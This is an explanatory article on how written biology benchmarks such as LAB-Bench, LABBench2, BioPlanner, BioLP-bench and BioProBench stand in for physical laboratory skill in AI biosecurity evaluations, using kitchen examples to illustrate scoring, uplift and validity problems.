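# Written Laboratory Benchmarks as Stand-ins for Physical Lab Skill

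## Why laboratory skill is tested in writing

A written benchmark of laboratory skill is a fixed set of questions about experimental work. Some questions include images, and examiners score the answers without anyone running an experiment. A typical question describes a failed experiment and offers several possible explanations, or shows instructions that contain a mistake. AI companies and biosecurity researchers use these benchmarks to judge how much a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) could contribute to biological work, whether beneficial or harmful.

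By early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialties. People often conclude from results like this that the model could do the work, or could guide an untrained person through it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions, in technical language, while readers often take the scores as "predictors of utility for novices", meaning people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. The conclusion may be true, but a score alone cannot establish it, because a successful experiment requires much more than a correct answer.

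A wet lab, or "the bench", is a laboratory where people handle physical samples, cells and reagents rather than work on a computer. A protocol is the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In a simple kitchen protocol, you dissolve sugar in warm water in a bottle, stir in dried baker's yeast, stretch a balloon over the neck, wait an hour, and measure the balloon, which fills with the gas that yeast makes from sugar. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. If the balloon stays flat, the yeast may have been too old, the water may have been hot enough to kill it, or gas may be leaking at the neck. Foam on the liquid would point to a leak, since only living yeast makes foam.

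There are good reasons to test laboratory skill in writing, and the most obvious is speed. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, says that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A written benchmark can be run in the days or few weeks that AI companies typically have between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

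Written testing is also repeatable, because every model gets the same questions and answer key, whereas cells, reagents and people differ from one experiment to the next. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, call benchmarks the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes such tests, makes a similar case in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* and adds that they are much cheaper than wet-lab studies (building a large benchmark can cost as much as a trial, though running it again does not). However, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the skill it stands for, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out.

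Written tests are also safer, because a specialist can write questions about a dangerous pathogen without anyone handling it. It would be irresponsible to give untrained volunteers the pathogen itself to find out whether a chatbot helps them. Even the Active Site trial, which used stand-in tasks, needed biosafety training for every participant, approval from an ethics board, and a panel of outside experts to weigh the risks of publishing the results.

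### From a score to a result at the bench

For a model's knowledge to end in a working experiment, five things have to go right.

1. The model can produce the correct answer when someone states the problem fully.
2. It also gives that answer to a vague question from a real user, who may write only that "the yeast thing didn't work" and say nothing about foam or water temperature.
3. The user recognises the answer as correct, prefers it to any wrong ones, and follows it.
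4. Hands, or a robot, carry out the instruction well enough.
5. Over the following hours or days somebody notices what has gone wrong and corrects it, often more than once.

A written benchmark measures whether the model can produce the answer. It also tests error correction, but less than the word "troubleshooting" suggests, because the question's writer has already noticed the failure and picked out the relevant facts, such as a flat balloon and foaming liquid. A beginner looking at the bottle may not think to check for foam. The benchmark does not cover vague questions, the user's judgement or the handling of materials.

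Elicitation means using good prompts, images and tools to get the best answer a model can give. Examiners usually take some care over it, but ordinary users often do not know how to do it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written biology problems and access to several models. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

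*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a starker case from medicine, a randomised trial in which online participants (nearly 1,300, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre) had to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever other sources they liked. Neither standard benchmarks of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted this. The trial involved no physical skill, so the whole loss came from the conversation and from what people did with the information they got from it. Laboratory novices face the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues suggest they may lack the background to spot a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask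 next, where a trained biologist would catch the mistake and ask again.

What matters for a person at the bench is uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than with the internet alone. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and 30% succeed with the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or 1.5-fold. A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift because it has no comparison group of novices. A model could answer every question correctly and provide no uplift if people could have found the same answers with a search engine.

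A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. Ho and Berg take a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score highly ambiguous. A model that cannot produce the right answer under good conditions is unlikely to help a beginner under bad ones, provided that the examiners elicited its best work. But producing the right answer is only the start of the chain described above.

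### Tacit knowledge

Handling is hard to examine on paper partly because much of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put in writing. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and argue that discussions of biological weapons pay too much attention to materials and digital information and too little to tacit skills. People learn these skills by doing the work or watching others do it. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, stress that reading journal articles is not enough.

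Jefferson and colleagues divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, using a classification from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people cannot pass on in words, so each learner has to practise. Stretching the balloon over the neck without tearing it is an example. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but seldom is, because people are unable or unwilling to do it or find it impractical. An experienced baker knows how warm the "warm water" in a recipe should be and how much foam healthy yeast should make. A thermometer reading and a photograph would convey most of that. The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, develops when experts from different fields work together.

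A written question can test judgement that nobody had previously written down, and that judgement stops being tacit once a specialist has turned it into a question with an answer key. Written questions cannot test hand skill. Ho and Berg accept this limit for multiple-choice tests, but they also argue that high scores should shift the views of anyone who sees tacit knowledge in the broad sense as the obstacle, since not all of it is somatic (held in the body). Their argument seems right.

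Troubleshooting may also take longer to learn than manual technique. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate from their own laboratory experience that manual techniques such as pipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid with a hand-held device) take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. Researchers still dispute whether tacit knowledge is the real barrier for novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans contend in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice from the models accounts for part of the failure. But if the ordering is roughly correct, troubleshooting questions at least aim at the skill that takes longer to learn.

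### Ten steps at ninety per cent

Even with good advice and steady hands, an experiment has many steps, and small failure rates add up. Take a procedure of ten steps, each of which a person gets right 90% of the time. Suppose that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that nobody may repeat a step. The chance of getting all ten right is

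$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or about 35%. Advice that is right nine times in ten would look excellent on most benchmarks, and a person who followed it faithfully would still fail in about two attempts out of three. Skill at single decisions can coexist with rare success overall.

Sceptics of uplift sometimes forget that, by the same arithmetic, modest help at each step could make a large difference to the overall success rate. Raising the success rate at every step from 80% to 90% raises the overall rate from about 11% to 35%.

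Neither assumption holds at a real bench, and the result is sensitive to both.

| What happens over the ten steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step 90%, independent, no retries | 35% |
| Nine steps at 99%, one hard step at 9% | 8% |
| Half of people never err, the other half get each step right 80% of the time | 55% |
| Every step 90%, one retry per step, every failure noticed | 90% |
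| Every step 90%, one retry per step, half of failures noticed | 57% |
| Every step 90%, up to three attempts at the whole procedure | 72% |

The average success rate per step is 90% in each of the first three rows, but the chance of completing the whole procedure ranges from 8% to 55%. A benchmark that reports only the average would not distinguish them. One hard step can make an otherwise easy procedure fail. The overall success rate is higher when errors cluster in the same people, because the competent people complete every step.

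Retries make the biggest difference. One retry at each step raises the chance of completing every step from 35% to 90% if the person notices every failure as it happens, but only to 57% if they notice half. The table also assumes that nobody repeats the original mistake, and a second attempt helps little if they do. Participants in the Active Site trial could attempt each task as often as they liked, so multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would understate their chances. Their main limit was time, since some tasks took several days and the laboratory closed after eight weeks.

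### What would show that a score predicts anything

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts the outcome it stands for, here success at the bench. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists it among several things evaluators should check, along with whether a test covers the full scope of a skill or only the part that is easy to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) concludes that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been properly checked to see whether they measure what their makers claim. It also warns against validating a new benchmark by its agreement with an older one, because the older one could be invalid too. Two written tests of laboratory skill may agree closely even if neither predicts success at the bench.

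To show predictive validity, researchers would need benchmark scores and bench outcomes for several models of differing ability. They might randomly assign comparable novices to a weak, an average or a strong model, give everyone the same physical tasks, and check whether the groups with higher-scoring models perform better. The models need to differ in ability because, if they all score near the top, their scores will vary too little to predict differences in bench results.

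Hong and colleagues compared people who had access to models with people who did not. They chose models that performed strongly on written biology benchmarks, and participants could switch freely among them or use several at once. The trial measures the uplift from access to good models, but it cannot show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would have helped more.

METR observes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, so newer models tend to be better at everything. Success in physical lab work might therefore rise with scores on written laboratory questions, but just as closely with scores in mathematics. To show that the laboratory questions are especially informative, researchers would have to show that they predict success in the lab better than an unrelated test does.

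METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each new model in between. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, so comparing models of different strength looks feasible. For now, the link between benchmark scores and trial results rests mostly on argument. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the policy research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. They also find that recent gains are mainly on difficult tasks, which they describe as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

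## LAB-Bench and LABBench2: questions about protocols and cloning

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, was among the first tests of whether AI models can do a biology researcher's everyday tasks rather than recall textbook facts. FutureHouse, a non-profit that aims to automate scientific research, released it in July 2024. According to its announcement (Rodriques, 2024, *LAB-Bench*), the test has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories.

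Only two of LAB-Bench's eight categories deal with laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA has questions about faulty protocols, and Cloning Scenarios cover molecular cloning, the joining of a piece of DNA to a carrier molecule that a host cell will copy. Five other categories cover finding and reading information in papers, supplementary files, databases, figures and tables. The last, SeqQA, covers working with DNA and protein sequences on a computer.

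The procedural questions are also a small part of the total. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to check whether later models had seen the public ones in training. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of evaluation code, has 108 ProtocolQA questions and 33 Cloning Scenarios. Together they make up about 7% of the 1,967 public questions, while questions about databases and sequences make up more than half. An average score across all of LAB-Bench is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model understands laboratory procedure.

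### How a ProtocolQA question works

Each ProtocolQA question is based on a working protocol into which the writer has introduced an error. The question describes the bad result that would follow and asks how to fix the problem. The options include the correct fix, several wrong ones (distractors), and "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to answer.

Here is an invented question of the same kind, about making yoghurt. The original recipe is to heat milk to 85 °C, let it cool to 43 °C, stir in a spoonful of live yoghurt and keep the jar warm for eight hours. The writer deletes the cooling step. The question shows the altered recipe, adds that the milk was still liquid after eight hours, and asks which change would fix the problem:

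- Use skimmed milk.
- Let the milk cool to 43 °C before adding the live yoghurt.
- Keep the jar in the fridge for the eight hours.
- Stir for five minutes after adding the live yoghurt.
- Insufficient information.

The answer is to let the milk cool before adding the live yoghurt. Bacteria in the yoghurt turn milk into more yoghurt, and milk at 85 °C kills them. Finding this answer requires knowing that the bacteria must be alive, noticing how hot the milk is when they are added, and inferring that the milk stayed liquid because they died. Real ProtocolQA questions require much more specialised knowledge, but the reasoning is similar.

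A test-taker can also get the answer without that reasoning. Someone who knows nothing about bacteria can rule out the fridge, because the recipe says to keep the jar warm, and may guess that extra stirring is too trivial to matter. That leaves two serious options. A model may also have seen the original recipe in training and detect the missing line without understanding its purpose.

The question is also simpler than a real failure because the solver knows that the written instructions contain a mistake. In a real kitchen, the recipe might be correct and the cultures in the spoonful of yoghurt might already have been dead when you bought it.

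### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Because models can decline, LAB-Bench has three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Precision is the share it gets right among the questions it chose to answer. Coverage is the share it chose to answer. If there are $N$ questions and the model answers $A$ of them, $C$ correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{C}{A} \times \frac{A}{N} = \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}$$

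Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 48 right. Its coverage is 60%, its precision is 80%, and its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. A second model answers all 100 and also gets 48 right, so its precision and accuracy are both 48%. The two models have the same accuracy, but the first gave 12 wrong answers and the second gave 52. A beginner who cannot recognise bad advice would be much better off with the first.

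Precision can also be misleading. Rodriques reports that some models scored above chance on precision in the Cloning Scenarios by declining the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones, without knowing how to work out any of the answers. For example, a model that attempts 10 of 33 questions and guesses 5 correctly has a precision of 50% but an accuracy of 15%.

### The expert baseline

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions. FutureHouse let its human participants use any tools except AI chat tools, and gave the models none. In 2024 the humans beat every model in every category, with the narrow exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision on questions about tables. On FigQA, the questions about scientific figures, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed close to chance.

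Those results are now out of date. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 79.7% on FigQA without tools and 89.0% with them, compared with 77.0% for human experts.

The baseline for the Cloning Scenarios is much less reliable. FutureHouse expected each one to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and Rodriques says the human participants often did not think the questions were worth their time. He warns that the baseline may be "unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists". The formula above shows how this could happen. If skipped questions count as failures, experts who answer 60% of the questions and get 90% of those right have an accuracy of only 54%. A model that answers every question and gets 55% right would then score higher than people with far more expertise.

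This matters because models passed the cloning baseline early. In a May 2025 preprint, Lennart Justen tracked the progress of 27 models from all the major AI companies on eight biology benchmarks over about three years. The best scores on ProtocolQA and the Cloning Scenarios more than doubled. Without tools, the top models had overtaken the reported expert baseline on three of the eight tests: the Cloning Scenarios, a set of graduate-level biology questions, and the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virologists. Three general tests of biological and medical knowledge showed signs of saturation, which means that models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them.

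Models had outperformed the experts on the cloning test but not on ProtocolQA. It is more likely that the people taking the cloning test didn't try as hard than that models mastered long cloning problems, which FutureHouse designed to be hard for humans, before they could match people at finding a mistake in a protocol.

Justen put the tests on a common scale by measuring how much of the gap between the experts and a perfect score a model had closed:

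$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{model accuracy} - \text{expert accuracy}}{1 - \text{expert accuracy}}$$

A normalised score of zero means the model matched the experts, and one means a perfect score. The scale is useful for comparing tests of different difficulty, but any error in the expert baseline distorts the score. If a model's accuracy is 70% and the experts scored 60%, its normalised score is 0.25. If the experts would have scored 80% with more effort, the same model answers would get −0.5 against that higher baseline.

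The date when models passed the cloning baseline is also a little uncertain. Later in 2025, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of tests by the organisation Concordia AI, counted only two models above the experts on the Cloning Scenarios, one of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The public set has 33 questions, so each is worth three percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 60% could score anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-70s by chance, so different testers may disagree about which models have passed.

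### LABBench2

By 2026 parts of LAB-Bench had become too easy, and its makers replaced it with LABBench2 (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which has just over 1,900 tasks. Most of the paper's authors work at Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. The new benchmark drops the multiple-choice options, so a model has to produce the answer itself. Many tasks also require it to read a whole file, or to find the right paper or database entry first.

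ProtocolQA2, the new protocol test, has 125 questions. Contracted specialists took protocols from public collections or supplied their own. Some of their own were unpublished, which makes it harder for a model to rely on having seen the original. The specialists then introduced an error that would clearly make the protocol fail and described the result. The protocols are longer than before, and in some cases the model receives the protocol as a PDF and has to find the error. In the yoghurt example, the model might get a ten-page recipe, learn that the milk stayed liquid, and have to name the mistake without any suggested answers.

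The cloning test changed more. Each old question covered a narrow aspect of a cloning project. In the new test, CloningQA, the model must design the whole experiment, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step. It writes the design in a simple formal language, and a program checks the parts and simulates the procedure from beginning to end. CloningQA tests planning much better because one bad component makes the design fail, but it has only 14 tasks.

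The following scores are from Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard. The runs with tools (web search and code execution) also used a high reasoning setting, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% |
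| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 41.6% |

The best model found 77 of the 125 errors. It beat the second-place model by four questions, too few to say which is better. These results date from January to March 2026, and the leaderboard has no newer models. Laurent and colleagues report no expert baseline, only baselines for models, so 62% might be well below a good laboratory scientist's score or about the same.

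The scores seem repeatable. Generality Labs, a separate group, rebuilt the test and ran GPT-5.2 on it in June 2026. The model scored 44.7%, compared with 41.6% originally, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result appears in Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* listing.

The cloning scores are harder to interpret. In June 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Edison Scientific's *LabBench2* page with 0.429, equivalent to six of 14 tasks. By August, Claude Opus 4.6 led Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard with 0.357, equivalent to five. The later page ranks models by their mean score, which was apparently enough to change the leader even though the models had not got worse.

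GPT-5.2 scored 28.6% on cloning (four of 14 tasks) in both the original test and the re-run. According to Inspect Evals, the model refused about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds. If it attempted about eight tasks and got four right, its precision was about 50% and its coverage about 60%. The low score came partly from refusals, so anyone using it as evidence that the model could not help with cloning would need to know how the model performs when it doesn't refuse.

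Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with biology. Laurent and colleagues note that a cloning task can involve DNA sequences of 3,000 letters or more, and that a design fails if the model copies them inexactly. Human biologists use special software for this. Models did much better when they could run code, and two of them did better when they received the sequence as a file rather than in the question. A model could therefore understand a cloning method and still fail because it miscopied a sequence. This is a real problem for anyone using the design, but better software could fix it.

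### What the fall in scores means

Across comparable categories, every model scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues give the differences in accuracy as "-26% to -46%" without specifying the unit. They probably mean percentage points, in which case a model with 80% on LAB-Bench would score between 34% and 54% on LABBench2. If they meant relative changes, it would score between 43% and 59%.

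It is tempting to conclude that the old scores were inflated by the same amount, and that models had been picking out answers they could not have produced. Part of the fall probably does have this cause. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $n$ plausible options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

If a model scores 60% on questions with four plausible options, it can answer about 47% of them without guessing. If it can usually rule out all but two options, as in the yoghurt question, a score of 60% means it can answer only 20% without guessing. Removing the options would lower its score by 13 points in the first case and 40 in the second, even if the questions stayed the same.

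But LABBench2 also has new questions, longer protocols, and files to search, so nobody can tell from the comparison how much of the fall is due to the missing options. Isolating their effect requires giving the same model the same questions with and without options. Scale Labs did this in a test of how well models predict scientific outcomes, and found them consistently more reliable with options. That supports the suspicion about the old scores, although the test was about predicting outcomes, not repairing protocols. OpenAI has also written an open-ended version of ProtocolQA for its own safety tests.

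LABBench2 does allow a fair comparison of another change, the need to find the source. For its questions about figures, the model gets the image, the whole paper, or no source. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores 66.3% with the image and 64.4% with the paper, but 42.6% when it has to find the paper itself, so almost all of the loss comes from the search. The drop means that the earlier test left out part of the job, not that the model lacked the skill it showed when given the figure.

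Whether the old or the new format better reflects lab work depends on who is using the model. Nobody troubleshooting a real experiment gets a list of explanations that is guaranteed to include the right one, which is a good reason to distrust the old scores. But ProtocolQA2 may be too strict, because its instructions limit the model to naming one error, to counter models' tendency to suggest several. A scientist with a failed experiment might be happy with three possible errors if the actual one is among them and the checks are quick. A list of three is much less helpful to a novice who needs three days for each check.

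### Would a high scorer be a useful assistant?

Rodriques argued that matching humans in all the LAB-Bench categories was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be a valuable scientific collaborator. He thought high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios would probably be enough for a model to add value to the work of human molecular biologists, and might also be necessary, since he found it hard to imagine a useful assistant that couldn't answer those questions. These claims about assistants are narrower than a claim about physical lab skill, which LAB-Bench never said a high score would prove.

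The claim that cloning is necessary now looks too strong. On LABBench2, GPT-5.2 Pro leads with 85% on questions that require finding and reading research papers, while the best cloning score is 36%. A model that finds the right paper could be very useful to a biologist, even if it should not be trusted with a cloning design.

The claim that high accuracy is enough has held up better, but only because "add value" is a modest standard. Models exceeded the expert baseline on the multiple-choice scenarios in 2025, but the newer models on LABBench2 still fail most of the tasks that require a complete design. High failure rates also extend beyond those 14 unusual tasks and last year's models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) has separate sets of tasks on designing DNA constructs and developing protocols. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 30.6% overall and 27.0% on the protocol tasks. Claude Opus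 5.5 came second on the protocol tasks with 19.0%, and three other systems were below 7%.

Many of the designs in *BenchBench-Cloning* contained substantial correct work but failed because of a few bad decisions. A mostly correct design can save a trained molecular biologist hours, because she can find and fix the mistakes. Rodriques had such a biologist in mind, not a novice, who may miss them.

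Asking the model several times would help only if someone could choose between the answers. With a 27% chance of success per attempt, three independent attempts would include at least one good protocol about 61% of the time. The true figure would be lower because a model is likely to repeat its mistakes on the same task. A computer can check three designs quickly, but a person who can't judge them may have to try all three at the bench.

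Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 does not cover carrying out experiments, or the unclear goals and repeated attempts over days or weeks that real research involves. In the benchmark's February 2026 launch announcement, also titled *LABBench2*, Laurent (2026) suggests moving future evaluations into the wet lab.

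## BioPlanner, BioLP-bench and BioProBench: writing protocols and finding their errors

Finding the mistake in a protocol is a smaller task than writing one, but written protocols are hard to grade. According to *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), this is because tiny details can change the result of an experiment, and because scientists can correctly describe the same technique in one line or in several paragraphs. A model's protocol may therefore look very different from the original and still work.

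BioPlanner limits what the model can write. BioLP-bench (2024) requires the model to find an error in a protocol without a list of options to choose from. BioProBench (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets models write protocols freely and measures how closely the results resemble the originals.

### BioPlanner: a protocol as a list of function calls

BioPlanner uses 100 protocols from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods. GPT-4, acting as a "teacher", reads each protocol and rewrites it as pseudocode, a simplified imitation of a computer program. It defines about ten functions per protocol, each standing for one kind of action, and writes the protocol as a series of calls to them. The details in brackets, called arguments, give the substances, quantities, temperatures and times. The yoghurt recipe would look like this:

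```
heat(substance="milk", temperature="85 °C")
cool(substance="milk", temperature="43 °C")
add(substance="live yoghurt", amount="one spoonful")
keep_warm(container="jar", time="8 hours")
```

A laboratory scientist checked the teacher's conversions line by line and found 59 of the 100 protocols fully accurate. Missing units were the most common error. The more serious omissions were mostly in long steps that explained how to handle a sample, so the conversion tended to lose the details most closely related to hand skill.

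The model under test, the "student", gets the title, a short description and the list of functions, but not the protocol. It has to write the calls in the right order and fill in the arguments. The program then compares its plan with the teacher's version in several ways. Function precision is the share of the student's calls that also appear in the original, and function recall is the share of the original's calls that the student included. The order score counts the fewest calls you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the student's sequence into the original, divided by the number of calls $N$ in the original:

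$$d = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{replacements}}{N}$$

A perfect match scores zero. For functions that match, the program also checks whether the student named the right arguments and how closely the text of their values matches.

Suppose three students plan how to make the yoghurt. The first copies the recipe and adds a final call to cool the jar to 4 °C. The second adds the live yoghurt before cooling the milk. The third gets everything right except that they keep the jar warm for 8 minutes.

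| Plan | Precision | Recall | Order distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chills the jar at the end | 80% | 100% | 0.25 | Yoghurt |
| Adds the live yoghurt too early | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | Milk |
| Keeps the jar warm for 8 minutes | 100% | 100% | 0 | Milk |

The only plan that works has the lowest precision. The 8-minute plan has perfect scores on all three measures and loses a little elsewhere only because one of its eight argument values differs from the original by one word.

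O'Donoghue and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given the functions in shuffled order, GPT-4 had a precision of about 93% and a recall of 88%, but its order distance was 0.72, meaning its sequence needed roughly seven corrections for every ten calls in the original. The high precision is not very impressive, because the list contained only functions that the protocol needed. When the researchers mixed in functions from other randomly chosen protocols and asked which ones were needed, GPT-4's precision and recall both fell to about 49%.

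A biomedical undergraduate with internet access had a precision of 87.5% on 20 of these selection questions. The student scored 55% on predicting the next step, and GPT-4 scored 57%. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 was worse at choosing what belonged in an experiment than at predicting the next step, but a single student is a very weak baseline.

### One run in the laboratory

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a generated protocol in the lab. They gave GPT-4 a tool for searching their dataset, and it used functions from the protocols it found to write two new ones. One was for growing the bacterium *E. coli* overnight and freezing it for storage, and the other was for growing a marine alga and extracting its DNA. A scientist judged both accurate and detailed enough for a competent laboratory scientist to follow. The team had no algae, so they ran only the *E. coli* protocol. The bacteria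 grew after thawing, while a control plate without bacteria stayed clear.

This is better evidence than any comparison of texts, because a quantity wrong enough to ruin the experiment would probably have left the plate empty. But the experiment was very easy, since growing and freezing *E. coli* is routine and the search had found an existing protocol for each half. The cells also spent only an hour in storage, so the run did not test whether they would survive longer storage.

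A biologist carried out the work and could have corrected small faults without noticing. The printed pseudocode gives the concentration of one ingredient only in a comment beside the instruction, so a robot that followed only the function calls would not have received it.

One success also cannot establish a success rate. If only 5% of such protocols worked, a single attempt would still succeed one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard one success rules out only rates below 5%. Nor is it evidence that BioPlanner's scores predict success, since the team did not compare high-scoring and low-scoring protocols in the lab.

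### BioLP-bench: one fatal error among harmless changes

Igor Ivanov designed BioLP-bench to test whether a model knows which details of a protocol matter. Each question contains a protocol with one change that would make the experiment fail and several that would make no difference. The model has to find the change that would cause the failure.

Suppose a bread recipe is altered in four ways: the bowl is steel instead of glass, the dough is kneaded for eleven minutes instead of ten, the salt goes in before the flour instead of after, and the yeast is dissolved in boiling water instead of warm water. Only the boiling water ruins the bread, because it kills the yeast. A model that remembers the original recipe can spot all four changes, but it still has to work out which one does the damage. In ProtocolQA, by contrast, there is only one change, so spotting it could be enough.

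The model answers in its own words, and a second model marks the answer by checking whether it identifies the planted error. Marking is much easier than solving, since the grader knows the answer. But even a good grader can distort low scores. Liu and colleagues compared the grading model in their own benchmark with human experts on a similar matching task, and the two disagreed about 6% of the time. Suppose that BioLP-bench's grader is wrong 6% of the time in both directions. A model that finds 12.5% of the errors would then score

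$$0.94 \times 12.5\% + 0.06 \times 87.5\% = 17\%$$

because there are so many wrong answers for the grader to pass by mistake.

The human baseline is 38%. Ivanov used graduate students for financial reasons, so experienced scientists might do better. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36%.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has more recent scores for four open models, which anyone can download. It also has their scores on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 200 multiple-choice troubleshooting questions, which can have more than one right answer.

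| | BioLP-bench | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 38% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| Code World Model | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% | 38.5% |

All four models match or beat the experts on SecureBio's test, but none scores close to the graduate students on BioLP-bench. Whether the models troubleshoot "at expert level" therefore depends on the test, although the two human groups also differed in experience.

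Stronger models than these are available. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page lists only one score for a frontier model, 37% for Grok-4.1 Thinking. Its developer, xAI, reported that score, and nobody has verified it. It is about the same as the score for o1-preview, which is more than a year older. Either progress on this task has been unusually slow or the two scores come from different set-ups.

Ivanov was puzzled by how poorly his test agreed with ProtocolQA. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA but 17% on BioLP-bench, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7.1%. He concluded that "we might not measure things we think we measure".

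Guessing explains only part of the gap. If the models guessed among four plausible options when they didn't know the answer, they would actually know about 37% and 31% of the ProtocolQA answers, which is still much closer together than their scores on BioLP-bench. The harmless changes may be what separates the models on BioLP-bench, since an easily distracted model would lose far more marks there. To find out, someone would have to test both models on the same protocols with and without those changes.

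### BioProBench: where models do worst

BioProBench is much larger. Liu and colleagues collected 26,933 protocols from six sources, including Protocols.io and the journal *Nature Protocols*, and turned them into 556,171 questions and exercises. Most are for training models. The benchmark itself uses about 1,000 items per task, and biologists checked every one. Liu and colleagues tested ten models from early 2025 or earlier.

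| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Choose the missing quantity, setting or action | 70% correct |
| Step ordering | Put shuffled steps back in order | 52% entirely correct |
| Error correction | Decide whether a step is right or wrong | 65% correct |
| Generation | Write the protocol | 43% of the original's steps |
| Reasoning | Set out its reasoning before judging a step or writing a protocol | 69% correct when judging steps |

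The ordering results are a good illustration of how small errors add up. Liu and colleagues measure partial success with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of steps:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The best model had a tau of 0.81, so it put about 90% of pairs of steps in the right order. It still got the whole sequence right only about half the time. Some of the sequences marked wrong may have been harmless variations, since the order of two steps doesn't always matter, but the scoring doesn't distinguish those from real errors.

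In the error correction task, the model only has to label a step right or wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. Of the steps GPT-4 Turbo labeled wrong, 80% did contain errors, but it caught only 16% of the wrong steps. A beginner who trusted every step it didn't flag would carry most of the errors into the lab. DeepSeek-R1 caught 66% of the wrong steps, but more than a third of the steps it flagged were correct.

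When models also had to explain what was wrong, their explanations often didn't match the actual error. DeepSeek-R1 did best on this measure with 45%, although 63% of its verdicts were correct. A correct verdict with the wrong explanation is not much use to someone who needs to fix the experiment.

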